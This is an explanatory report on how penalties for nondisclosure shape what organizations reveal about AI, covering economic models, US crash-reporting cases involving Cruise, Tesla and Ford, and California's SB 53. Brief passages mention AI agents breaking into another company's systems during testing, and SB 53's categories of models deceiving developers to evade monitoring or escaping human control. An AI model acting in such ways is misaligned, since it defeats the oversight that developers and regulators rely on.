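# How penalties for nondisclosure shape what organizations reveal about AI

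## What a penalty for nondisclosure does, and how organizations can respond

A penalty for nondisclosure is a sanction on an organization that fails to report required information, or reports it late or incompletely. Banks, airlines and employers have faced such penalties for decades, and rules about artificial intelligence now use them too. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office or face fines. YouTube requires people who post AI-generated or altered video to label it, and platforms with such rules can demote or remove posts that lack a required label.

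The case for penalizing nondisclosure is that organizations know things about their AI systems that outsiders cannot see. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and much of this never becomes public. Fines for nondisclosure are meant to bring out such information, but they also change how attractive every other option is to the organization, including some that leave the regulator knowing less than before.

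### What the penalty punishes

Suppose a company that sells AI software for reading hospital scans finds that a fault made the software miss tumours in several dozen patients. It may owe the patients damages, and a regulator may fine it for selling an unsafe product. Those sanctions punish the event itself, and a penalty for nondisclosure is added only if the company fails to report it. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, describe a legal regime of this kind as making a firm liable for two distinct wrongs: its employees' misconduct and its own failure to monitor, investigate and report.

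Lawmakers can punish nondisclosure heavily and the event itself lightly, so that organizations risk less by reporting it. European aviation law does roughly this. It makes reporting safety occurrences mandatory, treats the people who report them non-punitively, and requires identifying details to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, suggests a similar approach for the AI Act.

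Rules also differ in what must be reported. Some cover incidents, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Others cover the use of AI itself, such as in hiring or writing a legal brief. Incidents are usually unplanned, and the organization may not know one happened. Using AI is normally a choice, so the organization knows about it and can respond to a reporting rule by stopping or by calling the tool something else.

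*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists four parts that a reporting duty needs: a body that receives the report, a trigger that starts the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. The trigger is usually the moment the organization learns of the event. Most rules also set a threshold of harm, risk or AI involvement above which the duty applies. Across the twenty jurisdictions, only three provisions on serious AI incidents state both a deadline and a consequence, and two of them originate in the EU.

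### Five responses

The scan-reading company has five broad options once such a rule applies to it.

- It can file a truthful report, on time, with the damaging facts in it.
- It can report far more than the rule requires, sending in every odd reading and software hiccup, or describing events in vague general terms, to be safe from a penalty. This is defensive over-reporting.
- It can stay silent, or file a partial report: one that arrives on time but leaves out or hides the damaging fact (say, "a performance issue in a small number of scans").
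- It can avoid finding out. If nobody compares the software's readings with later diagnoses, nobody learns of the missed tumours, and a duty that starts with knowledge never starts. The short name for this here is not looking.
- It can stay outside the rule, by withdrawing the product, adding a doctor's signature so that the software no longer counts as making the decision, or relabelling it as something other than AI.

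Of the five ways a company can respond, only a truthful report gives the regulator the information the rule was meant to obtain. A penalty can push a company toward any of the five, and the size of the fine often doesn't determine which.

### When disclosure pays

A simple model covers the choice between reporting and silence. Let D be what disclosure costs the company: lawsuits, lost customers, a recall, management time. For an AI developer, D could include publishing test results that make its own safeguards look weak, which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) gives as a reason for reluctance to disclose. Silence costs nothing unless someone able to punish it discovers the omission. Call the chance of that p, the detection probability. On discovery the company bears the consequences of the event anyway, at a cost D′ that is typically somewhat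 higher than D because it now looks dishonest, and it also pays the fine F. A company that simply minimizes its expected cost discloses if

D < p(D′ + F).

Suppose disclosure costs an organization $10 million, discovery after silence costs it $12 million plus a fine F, and the probability of discovery, p, is 0.2. Silence then has an expected cost of 0.2 × ($12 million + F), which exceeds $10 million only when the fine exceeds $38 million. If the law caps the fine at $1 million, silence is expected to cost more than disclosure only if p exceeds 10/13, or about 0.77.

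Raising p is more powerful than raising F, because p also multiplies D′. In this example a detection probability above 0.83 makes disclosure pay with no fine at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses an inequality of the same form for compliance with data-protection law, and likewise puts detection ahead of the size of the penalty. It also shows how p can build up. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls, and spots a defect in an inspected control 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of catching any given defect in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. Put 69% into the example above and the necessary fine falls from $38 million to roughly $2.6 million. (This assumes that the omission is something an audit could find, and that the company cares about a penalty in year three as much as one now.)

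Now suppose the software stalled for a few minutes, no patient seems to have been harmed, and the company's lawyers are unsure whether the rule covers the event. A confidential filing costs $5,000 in staff time and has no public consequences. If q is the chance that the event is reportable, not filing has an expected cost of q × 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000 × q. Filing is cheaper once q exceeds 2.5%.

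So the same $1 million fine that is too small to get the missed tumours reported is large enough to prompt a report about almost any minor problem. A larger fine encourages both kinds of report. At $38 million, the level at which organizations start to report the serious event, reporting the trivial one is worthwhile if there is even a 1 in 1,500 chance that the rule covers it. Banks' reports of suspicious transactions are the best-known example of the excessive reporting that results.

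The option of filing a partial report complicates this further. Suppose the fine is $40 million, so that a truthful report has a slightly lower expected cost ($10 million) than silence ($10.4 million). If a vaguely worded report costs $1 million in legal fees and halves the chance that anyone uncovers the real story, to 10%, its expected cost is $1 million + 0.1 × $52 million, or $6.2 million. That is less than either alternative, so the fine leads the organization to file a report with little in it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a formal model of how AI vendors respond to oversight, accounts for this by counting only incidents that reach the regulator in actionable form. In that model, a reporting duty does little to make vendors reduce risk if its scope is narrow, incidents are under-reported or follow-up is weak.

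### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

Everything so far assumes that the company knows about the event, but a company can partly choose what it knows. The idea that liability can make ignorance attractive goes back at least to *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994). When a firm is liable for every wrong its employees commit, monitoring them lowers its expected liability by deterring some wrongs. But monitoring also raises expected liability by making the remaining wrongs more likely to reach the authorities, since investigators can subpoena whatever the firm found.

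In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees of an unmonitored firm break the law and the authorities catch each with probability 1/5, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring cuts wrongdoing by 40% but raises the firm's expected liability by half. A larger fine, whatever its size, would not fix this, because it would raise expected liability by the same proportion with or without monitoring. Arlen's later article, *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012), states the general condition that firms will detect and report wrongdoing only if doing so lowers their expected sanction, meaning the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

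A penalty for nondisclosure that applies only to what an organization knows has the same weakness, as the scan-reading company shows. If the company never looks for the fault, the missed tumours may still come to light, with probability 0.2, and cost it $12 million, but it can't be fined because it had nothing to report. Its expected cost is $2.4 million. If it looks and finds the fault, a $1 million fine makes silence the cheapest course, at $2.6 million, so knowing costs it an extra $0.2 million. Under a $40 million fine, the cheapest honest course is disclosure, at $10 million, and knowing costs an extra $7.6 million. The larger fine gets an informed company to disclose, but it also makes ignorance 38 times as valuable. The company will still look if catching the fault early saves it more than the extra cost of knowing, by preventing further harm and claims, but it may not look for a fault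 that would cost it little to leave alone.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a related result without any fine for silence itself. In their model, a firm does not know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm announces good results and withholds bad ones. Consumers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because a silent firm may not have tested. A firm that tests can therefore gain from a good result and lose little from a bad one. If disclosure is mandatory, a bad result reduces sales, so testing is less worthwhile and fewer firms do it. Either regime can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure reveals more of what firms have learned but discourages them from testing.

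Two details of the model affect how it applies to AI incidents. First, testing keeps some value even under mandatory disclosure, so firms test less but don't stop. Part of that value comes from good news, which an incident report never contains, so the incentive to look for incidents has to come almost entirely from the wish to fix them. Second, the difference between the two regimes disappears if firms must compensate every injury regardless of fault, because consumers then have no reason to care what the firm knows.

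Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, model a regulator whose audits cannot distinguish a firm that concealed a breach from one that never noticed it. They conclude that it may be difficult to find any level of sanction at which the reporting law benefits society, even under optimistic assumptions about how useful the reports are. Their earlier model, in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), gives a different result, in which firms spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, with the balance depending on how the authorities enforce the rule. Both results are theoretical and are not evidence of how firms behave.

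AI developers have plenty of room to avoid looking for dangers, either partly or entirely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a company could avoid documenting a dangerous capability, including putting little effort into a test, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, and never running the relevant test. A company can also test for a danger and not record what it finds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger unless a rule requires them to keep such records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that this already happens in cyber insurance, where firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

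The usual answer is to require organizations to look for problems. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, a firm that can escape liability by monitoring properly will do so once the expected fine for not monitoring exceeds the cost of monitoring. Courts then have to judge what counts as proper monitoring. Product regulators sometimes specify this, but their rules can be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A second tool is the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding knowledge can count as having it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) applies the doctrine to companies' automated systems and argues that a firm's choice not to run a feasible test would itself be evidence of wilful blindness. This helps when an executive orders a test switched off, but much less when the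 company never built one.

### When the rule covers the use of AI

A company can hardly claim not to know that it uses AI, so the main way to avoid a rule requiring it to disclose that use is to stay outside the rule's scope. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model creators on a content platform who can avoid AI, use it and say so, or use it and hide it. Viewers value content less when it has an AI label, and some creators' audiences react much more strongly than others. If the platform catches a creator hiding AI use, the creator suffers the same drop in viewers' valuation, a further loss of trust, and a penalty.

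This example applies the paper's formulas with the values behind its figures (a detector that is right 60% of the time, a 20% loss of trust, a 30% platform commission, and human production costs equal to half the revenue) and assumes that AI work is as good as human work at half the cost. With no penalty, about 51% of creators avoid AI, 26% hide it and 23% disclose it. A penalty worth a fifth of what a creator earns from a human-made piece ends the hiding completely, but slightly more than half of the former hiders give up AI, and the rest disclose it.

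Whether that is a loss depends on how good the AI work was. Wu and colleagues find that when AI content is moderately valuable, penalties high enough to eliminate concealment also suppress useful AI work, and that when it is very valuable, the platform does best with no penalty. Their platform maximizes its own profit, so these findings are not recommendations for a legislature that wants people to know when they are dealing with AI. The three-way split should still apply to legislation, though. A penalty for hiding AI use would also discourage using it, most strongly where audiences or customers dislike AI most.

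### What the model leaves out

The inequality treats an organization as a single calculating person who deals with the regulator once, but real organizations have reputations. If a company has reported honestly before, customers and regulators may believe its account of the next event, which would lower D. The effect is limited because outsiders who see some reports cannot tell whether they are seeing all of them. Arlen and Kraakman make this point about employees trying to judge whether their firm reports what it finds.

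An engineer may also report a fault because professional norms require it, whatever the fine. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that law deters by setting social and ethical norms of this kind as well as by imposing formal sanctions. If so, even a fine that does not satisfy the inequality could have some effect.

Whistleblowers raise p, the probability of detection. If each of thirty employees who know about the missed tumours has an independent 5% chance of telling the regulator, p is about 0.79, just enough for the $1 million fine to deter nondisclosure. This is one reason *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) expects a whistleblower programme to make other AI rules more effective. The risk of whistleblowing also gives a company that intends to stay silent a reason to tell as few employees as possible.

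Finally, people inside an organization have different incentives to disclose. Some statutes make managers personally liable for failing to report certain violations, and those managers may insist on a report that the company would rather not file. An executive who expects to leave within a year has less reason to disclose than the company does. The executive will be there for only one of the three audits described above, and so faces a 32% chance of detection, compared with 69% for the company.

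## Crash reports for driving automation in the United States

Since June 2021, companies that make or operate self-driving cars and advanced driver-assistance systems in the United States have had to report certain crashes to the federal government or face fines. This is probably the longest-running duty to report AI incidents that is backed by penalties. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, created it through a Standing General Order addressed to named companies. According to the agency's public guide, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA previously had few timely sources of crash notifications, and they were inconsistent across manufacturers.

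NHTSA has since reviewed thousands of reports. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice defending the current rules, NHTSA credits the reports on driver assistance with informing numerous investigations. The duty to report therefore produces useful disclosure, but it fell short with three companies. Cruise left the worst fact out of a report, Tesla filed reports months after the crashes, and Ford was slow to learn of crashes it was supposed to report.

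### What companies have to report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies only to the companies it names, 106 as of May 2026, and treats two kinds of technology differently. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in certain places or conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay fully engaged.

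A crash on a public road counts if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, the rule would not cover crashes in which the software handed back control, or the driver grabbed the wheel, a moment before the collision. The reporting deadline depends on how bad the crash was. Each row below covers crashes that don't meet the conditions of the rows above it.

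| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

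These criteria are mostly physical facts, such as whether an air bag opened. A company's lawyers rarely have to guess whether an event is reportable, so they have less reason to over-report defensively. NHTSA similarly defends its definition of a crash as a way to limit subjective judgement calls. It expects about 9,600 initial and updated reports a year, each taking roughly two hours of work.

A company's duty to report begins when it has "notice" of a crash, which the order defines very broadly as information about an actual or alleged incident that reaches the company from any source and in any form, including signals from the vehicle, customer complaints, news stories and lawsuits. The company does not have to have verified the information, which makes it hard to delay a report on the grounds that an internal investigation is still under way. But the order doesn't require companies to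 look for such information. Even after filing, a company must pass on new information it receives but, as NHTSA explains, need not take further steps to gather details.

The agency publishes the reports on its website every month. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative (a free-text account of what happened).

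A company that fails to report "timely, fully, or truthfully" faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. The original version of the order, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), set these figures at $22,992 and about $115 million. The current cap equals about 5,000 daily fines, so a single unreported crash would take more than 13 years to reach it, while 200 unreported crashes could do so in 25 days. The maximum penalty is therefore a much greater threat to a company that systematically fails to report than to one that files a single bad report.

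### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees met with NHTSA by videoconference. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, they described the accident without mentioning the dragging. They also tried to show a video, but technical difficulties prevented the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise gave the agency a copy of the full video the same day.

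The written report was due that day too, because the version of the order then in force allowed only one day for serious crashes. The order required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's account ended when the car first stopped. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company, Cruise again left out the second movement on October 11, when it filed the updated report required after ten days, and first reported the dragging on November 3, a month after the crash.

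California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The federal sanctions followed about a year after the crash and were small by comparison. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in exchange for deferred prosecution.

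NHTSA did not publish how it calculated the $1.5 million penalty. The one-day report stood uncorrected for 31 days and the ten-day report for 23. At the current maximum of $27,874 a day for each report, the fines would total $1,505,196, though the 2023 maximum was slightly lower. The penalty may therefore have been close to the legal limit for those two reports. The maximum depends on how long an omission lasts, regardless of its importance, so a company that hides a death for a month faces the same maximum as one that hides a dented bumper for the same time.

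The settlement also imposed reporting requirements that may have burdened Cruise more than the payment did. For at least two years, Cruise had to report its mileage by zip code, software updates, known traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to judge its own safety. The general order does not require companies to report mileage.

Losing the permits was not purely a penalty for nondisclosure. California also cited the safety of the cars, and it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had reported promptly and completely. Still, the consequences that hurt Cruise most came within three weeks, from a different regulator that had the power to stop it operating.

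The omission is hard to explain as a calculated risk, because the regulator already had the damaging fact on video. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report, published in January 2024, describes something closer to confusion within the company. More than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with regulators on October 3. Staff planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, and didn't point it out when the video failed to play properly. Senior managers were focused on correcting news coverage that seemed to blame Cruise for the initial collision. Quinn Emanuel criticized poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

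That last conclusion deserves some caution, since Cruise paid for the investigation and later admitted to a charge that includes intent to influence a federal inquiry. The conclusion and the admission are compatible if staff wanted NHTSA to focus on the hit-and-run driver and convinced themselves that handing over the video was enough disclosure. There is also some evidence that Cruise routinely gave too little detail. When it reviewed its earlier reports under the order, it found four others, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, that needed more detail about the incident and the role of its own system. If Cruise normally reported crashes this way, a larger maximum fine would probably have done little to change the report of October 3.

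### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla. The opening summary, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), lists more than 120 reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. It submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla attributed the timing to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

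Tesla took seven months to report one fatal crash, from November 28, 2023, to June 27, 2024. The day after reporting it, Tesla began work on an update to its system for detecting degraded camera performance, according to a record of a separate NHTSA defect investigation. The timing does not prove that the report prompted the update, but it suggests that leaving a serious crash unexamined for half a year can set back a regulator, and perhaps the company's own engineers.

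A report filed long after a crash isn't necessarily legally late, because the deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. If a car's message never reached Tesla, the deadline didn't start until the company found out some other way. If the message arrived but sat in a database that nobody searched, the order's wording suggests the deadline had started, since it counts vehicle reports received "in any form" as notice. Much of the audit concerns this difference. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that October, asks when the company first had notice of each crash and requests a chronology of every outage since August 2021 that may have affected its reporting. It also asks about faulty communication modules in the cars, and whether Tesla has finished going through "older data" that its systems had failed to flag.

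Two questions in NHTSA's letter concern crashes that Tesla's own data might not show. The agency asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry does not corroborate, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and that a newspaper had covered. An allegation in the press or in a lawsuit can meet the definition of notice, so a company that waits for its own sensors to confirm a crash would be applying a narrower trigger than the order does.

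If every listed report were a violation and at least 41 days late, the maximum penalty would reach the $139 million cap. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a fine or closed the audit. Tesla sent its first answers on November 21, 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", partly because they would show competitors how it finds and investigates incidents.

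The audit creates an awkward incentive for companies to leave past omissions uncorrected. NHTSA opened it after reviewing reports that Tesla itself had filed. Once Tesla realized that its systems were missing crashes, it went back through the old data and reported what it found, and the dates on those reports showed that they were late. A company that noticed the same gap and left the old data alone would have attracted less attention. NHTSA could still catch such a company, because it compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. But a crash in which an air bag opened and nobody was badly hurt may leave few public traces, and even those may not mention that driver assistance was on.

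### What Tesla's redactions hid

From the launch of its robotaxi service in Austin in mid-2025, Tesla also claimed confidentiality for the narrative in every crash report, so the public files showed only a line of boilerplate. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, no other operator of automated vehicles did this. Waymo, Zoox and others published detailed accounts. NHTSA received Tesla's full text, so the practice withheld information only from the public and broke no deadline. A confidentiality claim takes effect as soon as a company makes it, because the agency keeps the material confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

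In May 2026 Tesla withdrew the claims for all 17 robotaxi crashes reported by then. Most of the narratives were unremarkable. In seven of the crashes, another vehicle or rider ran into a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving. In five, the Tesla hit something while the software was driving: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. Three others involved a dog, a car reversing through a parking lot and a punctured tyre.

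In each of the remaining two crashes, the software had got stuck and an employee took over remotely, then drove the car into an obstacle. One car hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Remote staff at other robotaxi companies typically advise the software instead of driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla first used the code for remote driving when it reported a later crash in Houston, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. The data fields for the two earlier crashes did not identify remote driving, so the public could learn who was driving only from the text that Tesla had withheld.

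The secrecy probably did Tesla more harm than good. While the narratives were hidden, journalists had only the number of crashes. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles, compared with one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers of Teslas, according to the company. The narratives don't fully explain the difference, since other drivers also run into human-driven cars. But the robotaxi reports include scrapes with a chain and a trailer hitch, which an ordinary driver might never report, and readers couldn't know that until May.

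Outsiders can also compare a published narrative with the other fields in the same report. Electrek noticed that in one report from June 2026, Tesla wrote in the narrative that the car had stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but the field for the car's movement reads "Backing".

The change seems to cover only the robotaxis. A June 2026 letter from two senators still described Tesla as the only company that regularly redacts crash details (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The letter concerned crashes involving Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance system in Tesla customers' cars. ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge* reported that 99.9% of Tesla's crash reports had redacted narratives, compared with practically none at GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota. ArenaEV is a small news site and its count may be rough, but it is consistent with the senators' complaint.

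### Ford's missing crash signals

Ford had too little crash data, whereas Tesla had more than it managed to process. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body that investigates crashes but cannot fine anyone, published its report on two fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia involving Ford's BlueCruise. In both, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. NTSB (2026) found no sign that either the driver or the system had braked or steered just before impact.

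Both crashes easily met the threshold for a report. But the NTSB found that the data Ford's cars sent the company left out "direct crash parameters such as airbag deployment", and that Ford learned of crashes late. A carmaker without such data has no notice of a crash, and so no duty to report it, until it hears from someone else, such as an owner, a police officer, a lawyer or a stranger posting on social media.

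Ford may be avoiding crash data, and it has an incentive to do so. Adding crash signals to the data link would cost money and bring Ford more reports to file, more entries in a public database and perhaps more investigations. The order does not penalize Ford for leaving the signals out.

Ford seems more likely to have lacked an incentive to look for crashes than to have deliberately avoided learning about them. A company can leave a feature out because nobody required it and no customer asked for it. Proof of deliberate avoidance might be a signal that Ford had collected and then switched off, or internal messages weighing the data link against the reporting duty. The NTSB describes the problem as a lack of federal requirements for recording data and "inadequate manufacturer awareness" of crashes covered by the order, not as concealment. Tesla's behaviour also suggests that a reporting duty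 rarely decides how much data a carmaker collects. Tesla gathers a great deal of data from its customers' cars to develop its software, and has continued to do so even though this exposes it to far more reporting.

The regulator doesn't hear about the crash under either explanation, but the remedies differ. A court could treat deliberate ignorance as wilful blindness, but could hardly do so when the company simply never built the feature. The NTSB instead recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to carry equipment that notifies the manufacturer of any crash reportable under the order. That would shift the reporting duty from what a company knows toward what it is able to know.

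### Why crash counts mislead

Differences in telemetry make the published totals a poor guide to safety. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One receives an automatic signal when an air bag opens and learns of 95, while the other relies on owners and lawyers and learns of 20. If both report every crash they know about, the first appears almost five times as dangerous. NHTSA warns that a company with better data collection could have more reports because it is aware of more incidents.

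The problem is worst for driver assistance. Customers own most of these cars, and an owner who complains about a crash may not mention that the system was on. Automated vehicles usually carry many sensors and send detailed records to their operators, so their reports tend to be quicker and fuller. Even good telemetry can miss crashes, however. According to the senators' letter, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, and this has reportedly happened in several fatal Tesla crashes. Manufacturers still tend to learn of deaths from the police or the press, so the few reports from a company with weak telemetry may be disproportionately about the worst crashes.

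The totals also can't be converted into crash rates, because companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. A large fleet with a good record can therefore look worse than a small one with a bad record. Some companies have also misclassified crashes, reporting driver assistance as automated driving or the reverse. These errors affect compliance as well as the statistics, because the rules are stricter for automated driving.

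Publishing raw counts can therefore penalize the companies that monitor best. If customers and journalists judge safety by the number of reports, a carmaker looks worse each time it improves its telemetry, so the reporting duty gives it another reason to leave telemetry equipment out of its cars.

### The argument over narrowing the order

Critics wanted NHTSA to fix these gaps. Its 2025 amendment mostly went in the other direction and reduced what companies have to file.

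- Serious crashes are now due in five days instead of one, and companies no longer have to update a report at fixed intervals when they have nothing new to add.
- A driver-assistance crash no longer needs a report merely because a tow truck took a vehicle away.
- Automated vehicles no longer need a report when another vehicle hits them and the damage is $1,000 or less.
- When several companies have a duty to report the same crash, one report is usually enough.
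- Companies with no crashes in a month no longer have to file a report confirming that.

NHTSA estimates that reporting now takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. It justifies the cuts by saying that the order is "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and was not designed to rank companies. After reviewing thousands of reports, the agency concluded that those on minor collisions rarely gave it anything to act on, and that dropping them would free its staff to work on serious crashes. If a crash looks suspicious, the agency can demand mileage and other details in a follow-up investigation. It also rejected proposals to have someone verify reports before companies file them, because it wants to hear about crashes while the evidence is fresh.

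Consumer Reports, a product-testing and consumer advocacy group, welcomed the decision to keep the programme, which one of the incoming president's transition teams had reportedly wanted to abolish. But it objected that the new version exempts some reports and does little about underreporting. The senators' letter goes further, calling for data on mileage, fleet size and road conditions, and for reports of dangerous events without a crash, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. The senators mainly argue that carmakers advertise their systems as safer than human drivers while the regulator lacks the data to check. In its published safety statistics, for instance, Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, whereas the order uses 30 seconds.

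The agency has the stronger argument on minor crashes. Tesla would still have to report both of its early remote-driving crashes today, because the car hit an object, as well as all five crashes in which the car hit or clipped something while its software was driving. The exemption for automated vehicles mainly removes cases in which someone else bumped into a robotaxi, which provide little evidence about the software. Two of the other cuts look more harmful, because they probably make omissions less likely to be detected. When two companies had to report the same crash, one company's report could expose an omission by the other. And a company that had to confirm every month that it had no crashes could hide one only by making a false statement, whereas now it can simply leave the crash unreported.

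The critics are also right that the amendment does not reduce underreporting. NHTSA replies that notice covers information from any source, not just telemetry, and that it checks other records for crashes that companies have missed. This helps when a company ignores a lawsuit or a news story, as Tesla may have done, but much less when a car sends no signal after a crash and nobody writes about it. The current order expires in April 2028, and NHTSA is planning a permanent regulation to replace it, which gives the agency another chance to decide whether carmakers must equip their cars to detect the crashes they have to report.

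## Incident reports by developers of frontier AI

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report only events close to a catastrophe. By comparison, a robotaxi operator in the United States may have to report to the government when one of its cars hits a pole. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. State officials took the view that the law did not require a report, but OpenAI told the public anyway, and other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. The fine for nondisclosure can't directly explain those disclosures.

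### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
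- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
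- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The legal research institute LawAI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that only the deception category applies before anyone is harmed. Amendments to earlier drafts of the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

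A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. Cruise, by contrast, had to update its crash report after ten days.

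The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must publish an annual summary that anonymizes and combines the details. An honest report does a developer less harm when it is confidential, since customers and competitors won't read it. But nobody outside government can tell whether a developer has filed one.

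SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. The fines apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under the law if they don't. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The fine also doesn't grow by the day, so a developer that has already missed the reporting deadline may have little more to lose by staying silent. By contrast, NHTSA's daily penalty for a single unreported crash passes $1 million after 36 days and keeps rising.

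The chance of getting caught is hard to estimate but probably low for an incident that stays inside the company. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers are the most promising of these, because the law protects any employee who tells the authorities about an incident they reasonably believe the company failed to report. But according to LawAI, the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, and the law does not protect contractors, whom developers often hire for safety testing.

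Outsiders may not know which companies the law covers, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two companies publicly known to be frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be large enough to face fines.

### Rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union

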